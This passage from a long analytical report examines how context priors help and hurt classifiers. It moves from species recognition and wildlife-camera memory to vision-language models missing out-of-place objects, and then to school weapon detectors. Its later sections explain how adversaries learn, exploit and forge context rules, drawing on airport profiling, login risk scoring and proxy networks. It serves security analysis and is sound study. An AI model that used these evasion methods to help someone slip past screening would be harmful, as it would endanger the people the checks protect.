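The stronger classifier used larger images and longer training, yet it gained nearly as much from the prior as the weaker one. Larger images and knowledge of the location evidently correct different mistakes. The iNaturalist 2018 figure may be somewhat high, since the gain on that year's private test images was 8.3 points. Location gave the prior almost no information about everyday objects such as iPods, which people photograph everywhere.

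Location accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Leaving out the date lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points on either iNaturalist collection, though a school's timetable may separate situations more sharply than the seasons separate species. Missing locations had a larger effect. On a set of bird photographs, 40 percent of which had no location, the prior raised accuracy from 70.1 to 71.8 percent. When the researchers gave every image a location from a real sighting of the same species, accuracy reached 79.6 percent.

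In *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Chu, Potetz and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on the 2017 collection. Their simplest prior counted how often each species appeared among the training photographs taken within a certain distance. A second method used the same counts to allow only species that appeared at least once. A third added a small network that uses the coordinates to adjust each species' score, without changing the image classifier. The last trained a model on images and locations together.

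| Method | Large classifier | Small classifier for phones | Large classifier, species with under 100 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 70.1% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Prior from local counts | 69.4% | not reported | not reported |
| List of species seen nearby | 72.6% | 62.1% | 68.6% |
| Trained adjustment | 79.0% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| Image and location trained together | 78.2% | 72.2% | 75.6% |

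The prior from local counts made the classifier worse, even at the best radius, 100 miles. Both the prior and the list exclude species with no photographs nearby, so the 3.2-point difference between them must come from weighting the remaining species by their local counts. Chu and colleagues suspect that species were more evenly represented in the test images than in the training images. If so, the counts were a poor estimate of the base rates in the test images. Mac Aodha and colleagues may have avoided this problem partly by limiting how many records of each species their model used in each round of training.

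The trained adjustment, a small network that adds a number to each species' log-odds, did best with the large classifier. If image and location are independent given the species, the ideal number is the logarithm of the location's likelihood ratio, by Bayes' rule. Because the network learns from the mistakes the image classifier still makes, it avoids counting the location twice and makes no adjustment for a species the classifier already recognizes perfectly.

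Training the small classifier on image and location together worked better. Chu and colleagues reason that a small network has too little capacity to use any on learning the visual differences between, say, American and European magpies when location already separates them. With location, the small classifier was more accurate than the large one using only images.

Species with few training images gained 11 points from the trained adjustment, compared with 4.5 for the others. This gain may not carry over to rare threats such as a gun in a school. The species were rare in the training data, but many of them may have been common where the photographer found them. A gun is rare in the school itself, so the prior lowers the probability assigned to it.

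### A month of memory from one camera

A fixed camera can supply its own context, because it sees the same scene every day. Beery, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Context R-CNN*, built a detector that uses this history without anybody having to label it. It works in four steps:

1. A detector with fixed weights goes through up to a month of frames from the same camera. For each frame it stores a numerical summary of the most confident detection, with its time and position. The memory can hold about 8,500 summaries.
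2. For the frame under examination, the first stage of an ordinary object detector proposes boxes that might contain an animal.
3. An attention step compares each box with all the stored summaries, gives each summary a weight according to how relevant it appears, and computes a weighted average.
4. The network adds this average to the features of the box. The second stage then decides what the box contains and corrects its outline.

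A separate short-term memory does the same with the frames immediately before and after. On images from the Serengeti, the full system raised mean average precision by 17.9 points, from about 38 to about 56 out of 100. This is a measure of how well a detector finds each species without drawing false boxes, averaged over the species. The gain was 19.5 points on a second wildlife collection, but only 4.5 points on images from city traffic cameras, where the task was to detect ten types of vehicle.

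Much of the benefit came from very recent frames. A long-term memory of one minute raised the Serengeti score to 50.3, and a memory of one month raised it to 55.6. Wildlife cameras often take a burst of pictures when something moves, so a minute of memory mostly gives the detector more views of the same animal. These views add evidence about the animal itself, without any assumption about which animals are likely there. A weapon detector could use several frames in the same way without becoming more lenient in any particular place.

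The longer memory helped reduce repeated false alarms, a problem that security cameras share. A rock or bush that looks like an animal can set off a single-frame detector again and again. About three quarters of the Serengeti images contain no animal, and Beery and colleagues stored summaries from those as well. The network learned that an object in the same position day after day, including in empty frames, is probably background. Compared with a memory built only from frames with animals, including the empty frames reduced false alarms on empty images at every confidence level and raised the overall score by 1.7 points.

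Beery and colleagues then checked the 100 most confident detections in images that people had marked as empty. Of these, 97 were real animals that the people had missed. The other three were all of the same tree, which the detector had called a giraffe. A confident mistake can enter the memory and make further mistakes at that camera more likely.

The month of memory includes frames from both before and after the image being analyzed. That suits biologists, who usually analyze their pictures later. A gun detector has to decide at once, so it could use only earlier frames, and its gains may be smaller than those reported.

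### Results from 2025 and 2026

Location priors are now in everyday use. iNaturalist reports that weighting its image scores by a simple one-degree grid of past sightings raises top-1 accuracy from 75 to 83 percent. But on the older iNaturalist 2018 benchmark, newer location models have brought little further improvement. In *Learning Administrative Boundary-Aware Location Encoders via Reverse Geocoding*, Sharma and Marin (2026) tested several with an image classifier that scores 66.2 percent on its own. The best combination scored 77.3 percent, about the same as the 77.5 percent that Mac Aodha and colleagues reached from the same baseline seven years earlier.

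The largest recent gains come from models that are not specialists in wildlife. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested decision models, which are language models that assign a probability to each label on a list instead of writing an answer. Multiplying those probabilities by a location prior raised the accuracy of the four openly available models as follows:

- by 25.2 to 26.7 points on iNaturalist 2018
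- by 12.9 to 14.0 points on iNaturalist 2017
- by 3.8 to 6.0 points on satellite images
- not at all on everyday photographs

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because each wildlife image came with only 20 candidate species. The models also had more room to improve. A specialized image classifier with the same prior reached 73.5 percent on iNaturalist 2018, still ahead of all these models.

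Wongso and colleagues also tried writing the coordinates into the prompt. On the two wildlife collections, this added only 5.4 to 7.0 points, far less than the calculated prior did. A model given a picture's location may therefore still misidentify what the picture shows.

Context can even supply an answer that the classifier never learned. *ChiroEcho* (2026) describes a system that identifies bats from their calls. Its developers removed two species from the training data, then had the system recognize the genus from the sound and choose the species by location. This required a map that already included both species. The system named them correctly in 69.5 and 95.4 percent of recordings.

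Training a model on a camera's own past images can make it less accurate. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) sorted images from 546 wildlife cameras by date and tested each updated model on images from the next period, usually about a month. For 20 representative cameras, a general wildlife model with no local training averaged 75.8 percent. Ordinary training on all of a camera's earlier images reduced the average to 53.2 percent, and the score fell at all 20 cameras.

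A single camera's history is short, and its two most common species account for about 71 percent of its images on average across the collection. A model trained on such a history learns to favor those species and lowers its scores for species that have not appeared recently, even if it recognized them well before. The mix of animals and the look of the background also change from month to month.

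A more careful method, which changes only a small part of the model and corrects for how often each species appears in the training data, raised the average for the 20 cameras to 82.2 percent. Jeon and colleagues suggest further corrections, such as raising the scores of species missing from recent images, but the best settings depend on future data that an operator doesn't have. Local history can help a good deal, but a model that uses it without correction may do worse than one with no local data.

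### From animals to weapons

None of these studies tested weapon detection. The alert counts from Baltimore County do not measure how much context would help, because they do not compare the same detector with and without a timetable, a map or a camera's history. A useful field trial would make that comparison on the same footage and count the false alarms. It would also need staged weapons in every kind of location, to count how many the detector missed with and without context.

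The wildlife results should carry over best to false alarms caused by fixed objects. A camera that repeatedly mistakes a pipe on the wall for a rifle has much the same problem as one that mistakes a bush for an antelope, and a memory of the scene could help both. It would help less with a bag of Doritos that appears once in somebody's hand. Clarinets are an intermediate case because people carry them past the band room every day. A detector that learns this pattern will raise fewer false alarms, but it may also learn to discount long dark objects in that corridor.

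The gain would depend on how unevenly real threats are distributed. Species identification benefits because location can rule out nearly all lookalikes. If guns are about equally unlikely in every part of a school, location would add as little as it did for the iPods.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a prior introduces. A gain of 12.5 points means a net 1,250 more correct answers per 10,000 images. The prior might have corrected 1,300 answers and introduced 50 new errors, which would tend to involve animals outside their usual range. Results for the specialized classifier that Wongso and colleagues used for comparison hint at this. On iNaturalist 2017, the location prior raised its accuracy from 63.3 to 68.3 percent, but its remaining errors became more concentrated in particular regions.

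Threats as rare as guns in a school barely affect such averages, and some tests leave out the rarest cases. Jeon and colleagues exposed the damage from ordinary training by giving every species equal weight, but they evaluate species with fewer than ten images in a period separately.

The wildlife tests also rely on the future resembling the past. Mac Aodha and colleagues note that volunteers photograph some regions far more than others, but consider this a minor problem because the test images probably have the same bias. That is reasonable for toads, because they don't relocate to avoid being identified. The corridor example depended on how many attackers would move, which can't be estimated from animal photographs.

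## How context hides threats that appear where nobody expects them

Wildlife cameras mostly photograph animals where those animals live, but a gun in a school is almost by definition out of place. A classifier that uses context can correctly assign guns a low prior probability in a school corridor and, because of that prior, miss a real one. Context therefore causes some missed detections even when the person carrying the gun knows nothing about the classifier.

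Context is most likely to hide a threat when the object itself gives little evidence. A clear enough picture can overcome a low prior, but when the evidence is weak, the scene determines the answer. A vision system may take a blurred shape beside a railway for a train and dismiss the same shape in an office.

A system that only has to be right as often as possible does better to guess "no" about the blurred shape in the office. A safety classifier also has to account for the harm a miss could do. Learned context makes that harder because the classifier has already lowered the score for a threat in an unlikely place before the operator compares that score with the threshold.

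### A train in an office

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) measured how often vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, make mistakes when an object doesn't match its surroundings. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the computer mouse in a picture of an office but missed the prominent train. In another, it reported a ball in a picture of a baseball field that had no ball in it. In a safety classifier, the first kind of error would be a missed threat and the second a false alarm.

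The team began with 50 questions from POPE, a test of whether models can tell which objects are in a picture. The right answer was "yes" for half of them. The researchers kept the pictures and right answers but changed the object in each question. For a picture of a baseball game, they changed a question about a bat to one about a vehicle, which was also in the picture but has less to do with baseball. For a picture of a cow in the countryside, they changed a question about a truck to one about a sheep. Neither was in the picture, but a sheep would fit the scene better.

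They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the detection rate, or the share of objects present that the model reports).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is low if either part is low. Li and colleagues calculate it once for "yes" answers and once for "no" answers, then average the two. Tossing a coin would score about 50 out of 100.

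GPT-5 and three openly available models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions, but between 58 and 61 on the changed ones. With only 50 questions, chance could easily move the lower scores by ten points, but it could not account for a fall of nearly 40.

Li and colleagues attribute the fall entirely to context because the pictures were the same, but the objects were different. A vehicle in the background may be harder to see than a bat, and a cow looks more like a sheep than a truck.

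Their full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. For the "yes" questions, the team told GPT-5 which larger things were in a photograph, without showing it the picture, and asked whether a smaller object was there too. If GPT-5 answered "no", the object became a candidate for the test. For the "no" questions, the team used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to find absent objects that would suit the scene. Some mismatches are less extreme than a train in an office. In a sample of 300 questions, the team judged 125 borderline.

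Of 18 models and two object detectors, the openly available Qwen3-VL-8B did best, with an F1 score of 79.6. GPT-5 scored 78.6. Both score about 88 on POPE. To separate missed objects from imagined ones, the team compared randomly chosen objects with those selected to mislead:

| System | Missed, random objects | Missed, out-of-place objects | Imagined, random objects | Imagined, plausible objects |
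|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5% | 28.1% | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1% | 25.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 19.1% | 31.2% | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Emu3 | 32.8% | 51.3% | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 4.5% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5 missed about 50% more objects when they were out of place than when they fit the scene, and it falsely reported four times as many absent objects when they were plausible as when they were not. The detector missed far fewer objects than the other systems but reported nearly half of the plausible ones that were absent. A higher threshold would presumably have reduced these false reports but caused more misses.

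Some of the extra misses may come from size, because the out-of-place objects were always among the smaller ones in their photograph. But GPT-5 also did worse within each size class. It found 68 percent of small objects in the new benchmark, compared with 78 percent in POPE. For large objects, it found 84 percent and 94 percent. InternVL3 and Emu3 had a bigger drop for small objects than for large ones, as we would expect if context mattered only when the evidence was weak. But the drop for GPT-5 and Qwen3 was about the same for both sizes, so small size is evidently not the only thing that makes a model rely on the scene.

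Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions about other photographs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training favored those that scored better than the rest. Its F1 score rose from 79.6 to 82.8, and its results on two other tests of imagined content did not get worse. Most of the improvement came from a drop in imagined objects, from 15.3 to 10.2 percent, while missed objects fell only from 25.5 to 24.1 percent. A safety classifier with the same results would raise a third fewer false alarms in misleading scenes but miss almost as many threats as before.

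### Context that nobody supplied

None of these models received a schedule, a map or a location. They learned which things go together from their training pictures, because these patterns help predict the right label. Gun detectors may pick up clothing, backgrounds and poses in the same way. An operator who supplies no context therefore still gets a classifier that uses it.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed how much a model can depend on a familiar background. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs from those cameras and from nine others in the region. It misidentified 19 percent of animals at the original cameras and 41 percent at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each photograph to the animal reduced the error rates to 8 and 20 percent.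 The rate was still more than twice as high at the new cameras, perhaps because a crop keeps the lighting, the camera angle and some of the background. Detectors that located the animals declined much less at new cameras, from about 77 to 71 out of 100.

A school that buys a detector trained on other buildings is in a similar position to the biologists with new cameras. The supplier may have tested the detector on backgrounds that also appeared in its training data.

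Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A leading detector missed the elephant in some positions and labeled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room. Pasted objects have hard edges that real photographs lack, so the elephant being out of place isn't the only possible cause of these errors.

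Rosenfeld and colleagues isolated the effect of the background better in another experiment. A detector had labeled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the detector's box around the cat did not change the label. When they also blacked out the background inside the box, the label changed to "cat". When they then put random noise outside the box, it changed to "dog". The pixels around an object can thus change its label even when the object stays the same.

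Cutting an object out of its scene and showing the classifier only the object helps some models, but not all. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that removing the background from altered pictures of familiar subjects raised the counting accuracy of five models by 21 points on average. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the model LLaVA recognized 71 percent of objects without their background and 62 percent with it, but another model, InternVL, did better with the background. A system also has to find an object before it can cut it out, and it may miss an out-of-place gun at that step.

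### Whether newer models and better training help

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested five families of vision models on photographs sorted by how often the objects in them usually appear together. They measured this with normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both objects. The result is positive for pairs that appear together more often than chance predicts, such as a toaster and a microwave, and negative for pairs that appear together less often, such as a toaster and a car. All five families did worse when an object appeared in an unusual pairing, by 5.4 to 11.0 points. More training data did not reliably help. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and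 11.0 for a version trained on two billion.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested newer chatbots on 4,500 pictures of things that are rare but possible, such as a square watermelon. They asked each question first without the picture, to get the model's guess, and then with it. When the guess was wrong, GPT-5.5 repeated it after seeing the picture in 26 percent of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30 percent. The questions cover customs and scientific facts as well as objects, so these percentages don't measure how often the models miss out-of-place objects.

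Larger models seem to depend less on expectations, though the best models Ma and colleagues tested still depend on them a good deal. In all six families of open models, the largest model repeated its wrong guess less often than the smallest. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the share fell from 52 to 30 percent. These totals are somewhat more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion that larger models do not solve the problem.

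Changing the training pictures is a more direct approach. Gairola and colleagues pasted cut-out objects into training photographs, choosing unlikely combinations more often, and added a small number of computer-generated scenes with objects that rarely appear together. They compared this with other methods on DINOv3, a general vision model that they trained to list the objects in a picture:

| Training method | F1, ordinary photographs | Loss in unusual company, photographs | F1, generated scenes with never-paired objects |
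|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9 | 5.5 points | 62.6 |
| Photographs stitched together (Mosaic) | 69.6 | 4.0 points | 70.6 |
| Objects pasted in without regard to context (XPaste) | 82.1 | 4.1 points | 95.0 |
| Pasting that favors unlikely combinations | 82.5 | 3.9 points | 96.1 |

Stitching photographs together narrowed the gap on real photographs only because it reduced accuracy more on usual combinations than on unusual ones. Pasting did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, and most of its benefit came without any special choice of objects. But the improvement was much smaller on real photographs than on generated scenes, and about 70 percent of the original gap remained. For Co-DINO, a specialized detector, a similar method reduced the gap on photographs only from 9.2 to 8.5 points.

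The equivalent for a gun detector would be to train it on pictures of guns in classrooms, beside lunch trays and in the hands of people in ordinary clothes. It would also need pictures of harmless objects held by people in camouflage. Without these, it might just learn to raise more alarms everywhere.

Suppressing what a model has already learned can have worse side effects. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) warns that weakening a model's expectations indiscriminately may correct errors on odd pictures but cause new ones on ordinary pictures. Ma and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, which repeated its wrong guess in 43 percent of cases. Training that penalized answers the model would have given without a picture reduced this to 32 percent, but lowered its score on a visual reasoning test from 56 to 42. Training it instead on short descriptions of rare but real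 situations reduced the share to 35 percent, with a reasoning score of 57. Asking the model to think step by step increased the share to 48 percent.

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still choose when to tell it about the situation. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) showed models odd pictures along with a false sentence describing what people would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 8 percent. The score rose to 84 percent when the model first described the picture without the sentence and a second step then weighed the description against the sentence.

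The size of the benefit varied. The two-step method helped five of the six models and hurt the other. When a different AI model had written the false sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent without the method. Still, a school that wants its classifier to know about a dress-up day has a reason to supply the calendar only after the classifier has recorded what is visible.

### What people miss

Human reviewers see only the pictures that raise an alarm, so they cannot catch threats that the classifier misses because of context. If the context the classifier has learned keeps a gun's score below the alarm threshold, no reviewer sees the picture. Reviewers can dismiss false alarms, but context affects their judgment too.

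Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, described five relations between an object and its setting. Objects normally rest on something, block the view of what is behind them, appear in certain kinds of scene, occupy certain positions there and have a familiar size. In their experiments, people read the name of an object, saw a scene and judged whether the object was in it. According to *Statistics of high-level scene context*, breaking any of the five relations made people slower and less accurate, and breaking several made them worse still. A gun lying on a classroom desk breaks only one relation, because guns don't usually appear in classrooms.

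Researchers still disagree about whether people see such objects less clearly or are just less willing to report them. Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, repeated the experiment and again found better performance for objects that fit the scene, but the advantage disappeared once they controlled for people's readiness to say yes. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* explains how the original 1982 analysis could have produced this advantage. After reading an object's name, people were more likely to report that object in a scene where it belonged, even when it was absent. The analysis pooled these false alarms with those from scenes where the object did not belong.

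Suppose people detect 80 percent of objects that fit the scene, with a false alarm rate of 30 percent, and 70 percent of out-of-place objects, with a false alarm rate of 20 percent. Psychologists measure how well people tell present objects from absent ones with d′, the distance between two bell curves, which was 3 for the gun detector in the corridor example. Here d′ is 1.37 for both kinds of object, so people see them equally well. If we instead use the average false alarm rate of 25 percent for both, d′ becomes 1.52 for fitting objects and 1.20 for out-of-place ones, a difference caused entirely by the averaging.

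Later experiments have found an advantage for objects that fit the scene, even when people are not shown a name first. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* describes one in which people saw color photographs for 80 milliseconds and were asked to name what they had seen. This method avoids the problem with the 1982 design, although people can still use the scene to guess.

Reviewers of gun alerts are in much the same position as the 1982 participants, because the software has already named the object. If the scene suits a gun, they may be too ready to confirm the alert, as perhaps happened with the clarinet and the camouflage. In an ordinary classroom, they may be too ready to dismiss a real gun. The harm to victims is much the same whether the reviewer fails to see the gun or sees something and decides that a gun is unlikely.

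People who can examine a picture properly are much better than some models at recognizing objects in unusual combinations. Gairola and colleagues asked people to list everything they could identify in 200 generated scenes. Participants named the main object in 98.3 percent of scenes where it appeared alone, and in 97.3 percent of scenes where it appeared with things it never accompanied in the training photographs. For the standard version of DINOv3, the figures were 98 and 67 percent. An operator could use this ability by having people review a random sample of pictures that raised no alarm. But if threats are as rare as guns in a school, the sample would almost never contain one, so the operator would need to stage weapons to measure the miss rate.

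## How adversaries learn a context rule and turn it to their advantage

In the corridor example, the context rule lost its advantage once about 14 attackers moved to the band corridor. To move there on purpose, they would need to know that the detector was more lenient outside the band room and be able to take a gun that way. An attacker can meet one condition without the other. A thief may know that a bank never questions logins from a customer's house but have no way of appearing to be there. A student who carries a gun past the band room because it is the shortest way to class benefits from the lenient threshold without knowing it exists.

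### How people find out the rule

The U.S. government tried to keep a context rule secret in its airports. From 1999, the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) compared records about each passenger with a confidential profile and selected the closest matches for extra checks. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) points out that passengers could still learn how the profile treated them, because they knew whether guards had unpacked their bags, questioned them or sent them to a separate line. The paper's example is Charles Simonyi, Microsoft's chief architect, who realized after repeated searches that security staff were singling him out. An earlier profile probably selected him, since his article dates from 1997, a year before the first version of CAPS was ready.

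Cameras reveal less to bystanders than airport searches do. Bystanders see nothing when a gun detector raises no alarm, and they normally wouldn't notice an alert that reviewers cancel within two minutes, as they did at Kenwood. Students learn mainly from the rare alert that brings police. A walk-through weapons detector is more like an airport search, because everyone in line can see whose bag sets it off.

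Adversaries don't need to test a rule that follows the school calendar to learn it. Bell times, football practice and concerts are common knowledge, and schools have to announce dress-up days so that students can take part.

A rule that rarely changes also gives people more time to learn it. The Department of Justice reviewed the CAPS profile for discrimination, and Chakrabarti and Strauss presume that the profile stayed the same for long periods between reviews. The associations a classifier learns about context can last just as long, because they stay the same until somebody retrains it.

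Students also know the building. After three years at a school, a student has learned, without trying, much of what an attacker might research. The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) examines 41 planned attacks at American schools between 2008 and 2017. One 15-year-old, who killed a classmate and injured three others, had drawn maps of the school. The study's examples of research on a target include noting where the cameras were and watching the school police officer to learn their routine.

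### Why secrecy helps only in part

Online services provide better evidence of how much outsiders can learn about a rule that a company doesn't disclose. Many services check the context of a login, such as location and device, and ask for more proof of identity when something looks unusual. In *Is This Really You?*, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020) observed how eight large services responded to logins on the researchers' own test accounts. At Google, Amazon, LinkedIn and GOG.com, they worked out roughly which facts mattered and found that the internet address, which indicates location, mattered most. They got only a partial answer at Facebook, and Steam, Twitch and Apple's iCloud showed no reaction that revealed a rule.

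An outsider can't tell what the lack of a reaction means. Those three services may have had no such check, may have relied on facts that the researchers did not vary, or may have quietly warned their own staff. Hiding the response therefore protects a rule better than just not publishing the rule. But a service that wants a suspicious user to prove their identity has to ask, which reveals that something about the login looked wrong. If the service protects only its important accounts this way, asking also reveals that the account is important.

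Secrecy discourages outsiders from looking for flaws. During the same tests, Wiefling and colleagues found that one of Facebook's identity checks displayed the account holder's full phone number. Facebook fixed the problem two days after they reported it.

A secret rule takes more time and effort to learn. Secrecy can stop someone who has only one attempt, but it does much less against someone who can try again.

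### What a patient attacker gains from an airport profile

Chakrabarti and Strauss built a simple probability model of an attacker who keeps trying. Every passenger goes through ordinary screening, which consists of a metal detector and basic questions. The airport also has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers more thoroughly. It can pick all 8 percent at random, or it can pick 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random. A thorough search catches an armed attacker 75 percent of the time, and ordinary screening does so 25 percent of the time. If s is the attacker's chance of getting the thorough search, then:

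chance of catching the attacker = 0.75 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5 × s

If the airport selects passengers only at random, an attacker has an 8 percent chance of being selected for extra screening, and the airport catches 29 percent of attackers. If it uses the profile, an attacker whom the profile never flags has only a 2 percent chance of being selected, at random, and the airport catches 26 percent of such attackers. The paper reports a gap of four percentage points, but its own figures give three.

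An attacker whom the profile sometimes flags has a higher s. If the profile has a 6 percent chance of flagging the attacker, s is 8 percent at both airports, so they are equally likely to catch the attacker. Below 6 percent, random selection catches more attackers.

Chakrabarti and Strauss invented the 75 and 25 percent catch rates. They took the 8 and 2 percent from published estimates of how many passengers CAPS selected, since the true figure was confidential. The 6 percent limit would be the same for any pair of catch rates, as long as thorough searches work better than ordinary screening, but the size of the loss depends on the rates. In the paper's version the loss looks small mainly because ordinary screening makes most of the catches. If thorough searches caught 95 percent of attackers and ordinary screening only 5 percent, the profile would reduce the airport's chance of catching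 the unflagged attacker from 12.2 to 6.8 percent.

By the same formula, profiling catches many more attackers than random selection does when they know nothing about the profile. A profile that flagged half of them would catch 51 percent, compared with 29 percent for random selection. The paper claims that any such system is "bound to be less secure" than random selection, but its model supports that only for attackers who have found out that the profile is unlikely to flag them.

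Adversaries can learn which of them a profile flags by flying unarmed, which is legal and gives the guards no reason to arrest them. Suppose the profile flags half of a group's members on 90 percent of their flights and the other half on 1 percent. A member chosen at random has a 46 percent chance of being flagged. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 9 percent for a member who has already flown once without being flagged, and to about 2 percent after two such flights, which is below the limit of 6 percent.

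The real scores were secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated several possibilities, with 7,000 attacks for each combination of scores and number of trips. Attackers scored 50 out of 100 on average and other passengers 30 in a moderately accurate profile, compared with 70 and 20 in a highly accurate one. The profile did worse than random selection once the group required about four unflagged trips before an attack, and after six it was useless. Its accuracy made little difference because the simulated group could keep recruiting until somebody passed, and a better profile only made the search longer. A real group might run out of people or money, or attract attention in some other way.

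The paper also cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence of how easily terrorists could evade CAPS, because the system failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 hijackers. That implies it flagged the other nine, or 47 percent, compared with at most 8 percent of passengers overall, so the profile was far better than chance at picking out the hijackers. The flags didn't stop them because a flag at that time led only to a scan of checked bags for explosives, and the hijackers carried knives.

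Chakrabarti and Strauss recommend spending the money on ordinary screening instead. If ordinary screening caught 40 percent of attackers rather than 25, the airport with random selection would catch 42.8 percent. But the airport with the profile would also catch more unflagged attackers, 40.7 percent rather than 26, so better ordinary screening is worth having with or without a profile.

### Choosing a lenient context

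An adversary who knows the rule can exploit it in several ways, depending on what they control. The simplest is to act where or when the rule is lenient. A 14-year-old in the U.S. Secret Service study looked into the schedules and security of schools he had attended. He chose to attack his former elementary school based partly on his middle school's stronger security, how quickly police would reach each school, and the elementary school's closeness to his home. According to Chakrabarti and Strauss, Ahmed Ressam, who tried to bomb Los Angeles International Airport in 1999, picked it because its security had seemed lax when he flew through it earlier that year.

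In such cases, checking the location more carefully would not help, because the attacker really is at the elementary school or in the band corridor. A group can exploit profiling in the same way, by sending the member who would get the least scrutiny.

An attacker's purpose limits their choice of place. In 30 of the 41 school attacks, the attacker was after a particular person, who might be far from the band room. This limit is weaker if a lenient entrance leads to the rest of the building, because an attacker who gets a gun through it can then carry it anywhere inside.

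### Forging the context

Other adversaries stay where they are and give the system false information. On the way to Los Angeles, Ressam presented identification in a false name, and the background check found nothing. A customs officer, Diana Dean, later noticed that he seemed nervous and had the car searched, which uncovered the explosives. Dean also singled out one traveler, but she did so because of how he behaved in front of her, which is harder to falsify than a record.

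The best measurements come from login checks. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, studied 31.3 million login attempts over a year at a service of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. For each fact about a login, such as the network or the browser, their check calculates a ratio:

share of all logins with this value / share of this user's past logins with this value

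For each fact about a login, the system divides how common the fact is among all logins by how common it is among the customer's own. If 1 percent of all logins come from a certain network but 80 percent of the customer's do, the ratio is 0.0125 and the login looks safer. The system multiplies these ratios, giving extra weight to facts that are harder to fake, and requires further proof of identity if the result exceeds a threshold. Each ratio is close to the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, with all logins standing in for attacks. Forgery works because a thief who appears to be on the customer's usual network gets the same 0.0125 as the customer.

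Most attackers didn't go to that trouble. About 97 percent of the attacks the researchers identified came from outside the victim's country. But the researchers applied their check to recorded logins, so these attackers were not responding to it. To test attackers who copy more, the team assumed the attackers already had the password and measured how much inconvenience it would take to stop them. The table shows the result for a typical customer with 12 earlier logins.

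| What the attacker copies | Attackers stopped | How often the customer must give extra proof |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing about the victim | 98% | Every 12 logins |
| The victim's country | 98% | Every 6 logins |
| A likely location, device and browser | 98% | Every 6 logins |
| Whatever 87 real intruders copied | 78% | Every 6 logins |
| Whatever 87 real intruders copied | 90% | Every login |

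Forgery therefore leads to more false alarms for honest customers. To stop 90 percent of the real intruders, the service would have to question the typical customer every time, so using context would not spare that customer any questions. At the more tolerable setting, 19 of the 87 intruders would have got in. The true share may be higher, because the 87 are only the intruders whom Telenor's security team noticed, and those who copied their victims best may have been missed.

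Wiefling and colleagues suggest measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the service and the user. An attacker would then need a device physically near the victim, which is harder to arrange than a false address. But criminals can rent access to other people's home devices on a large scale. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups using one such network, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Another network, SocksEscort, had offered about 369,000 internet addresses since 2020. Its customers used them to hide their locations while taking over bank and cryptocurrency accounts, and one victim in New York lost about $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud*. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in July that the FBI had seized hundreds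 of domains belonging to a third service, NetNut, which security firms had linked to at least two million compromised devices.

Criminals have also sold the rest of the context ready-made. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) examines an invitation-only Russian platform that offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users, including details of their devices and behavior. A similar market, Genesis, listed more than two million identities, priced from $0.70, by the time police shut it down in April 2023. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) states that buyers could enter a victim's account without triggering checks on location, browser or operating system. These reports show that individual criminals no longer need the skill to forge context themselves, though they don't establish how often forged context succeeds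 overall.

Forged context is most dangerous where the user supplies it, as when somebody tells a chatbot that they are a nurse. It is a smaller problem for a school's cameras, because the school knows where each camera hangs and keeps its own calendar. An attacker would have to break into the system to change that information.

### Resembling what the classifier expects

An adversary can also change how the threat looks without changing the place or the data. On a day when many students wear camouflage, an attacker in camouflage fits in. Picking that day deliberately would be choosing a lenient context, and showing a false student card would be forgery. One person could do all three, but each calls for a different defense.

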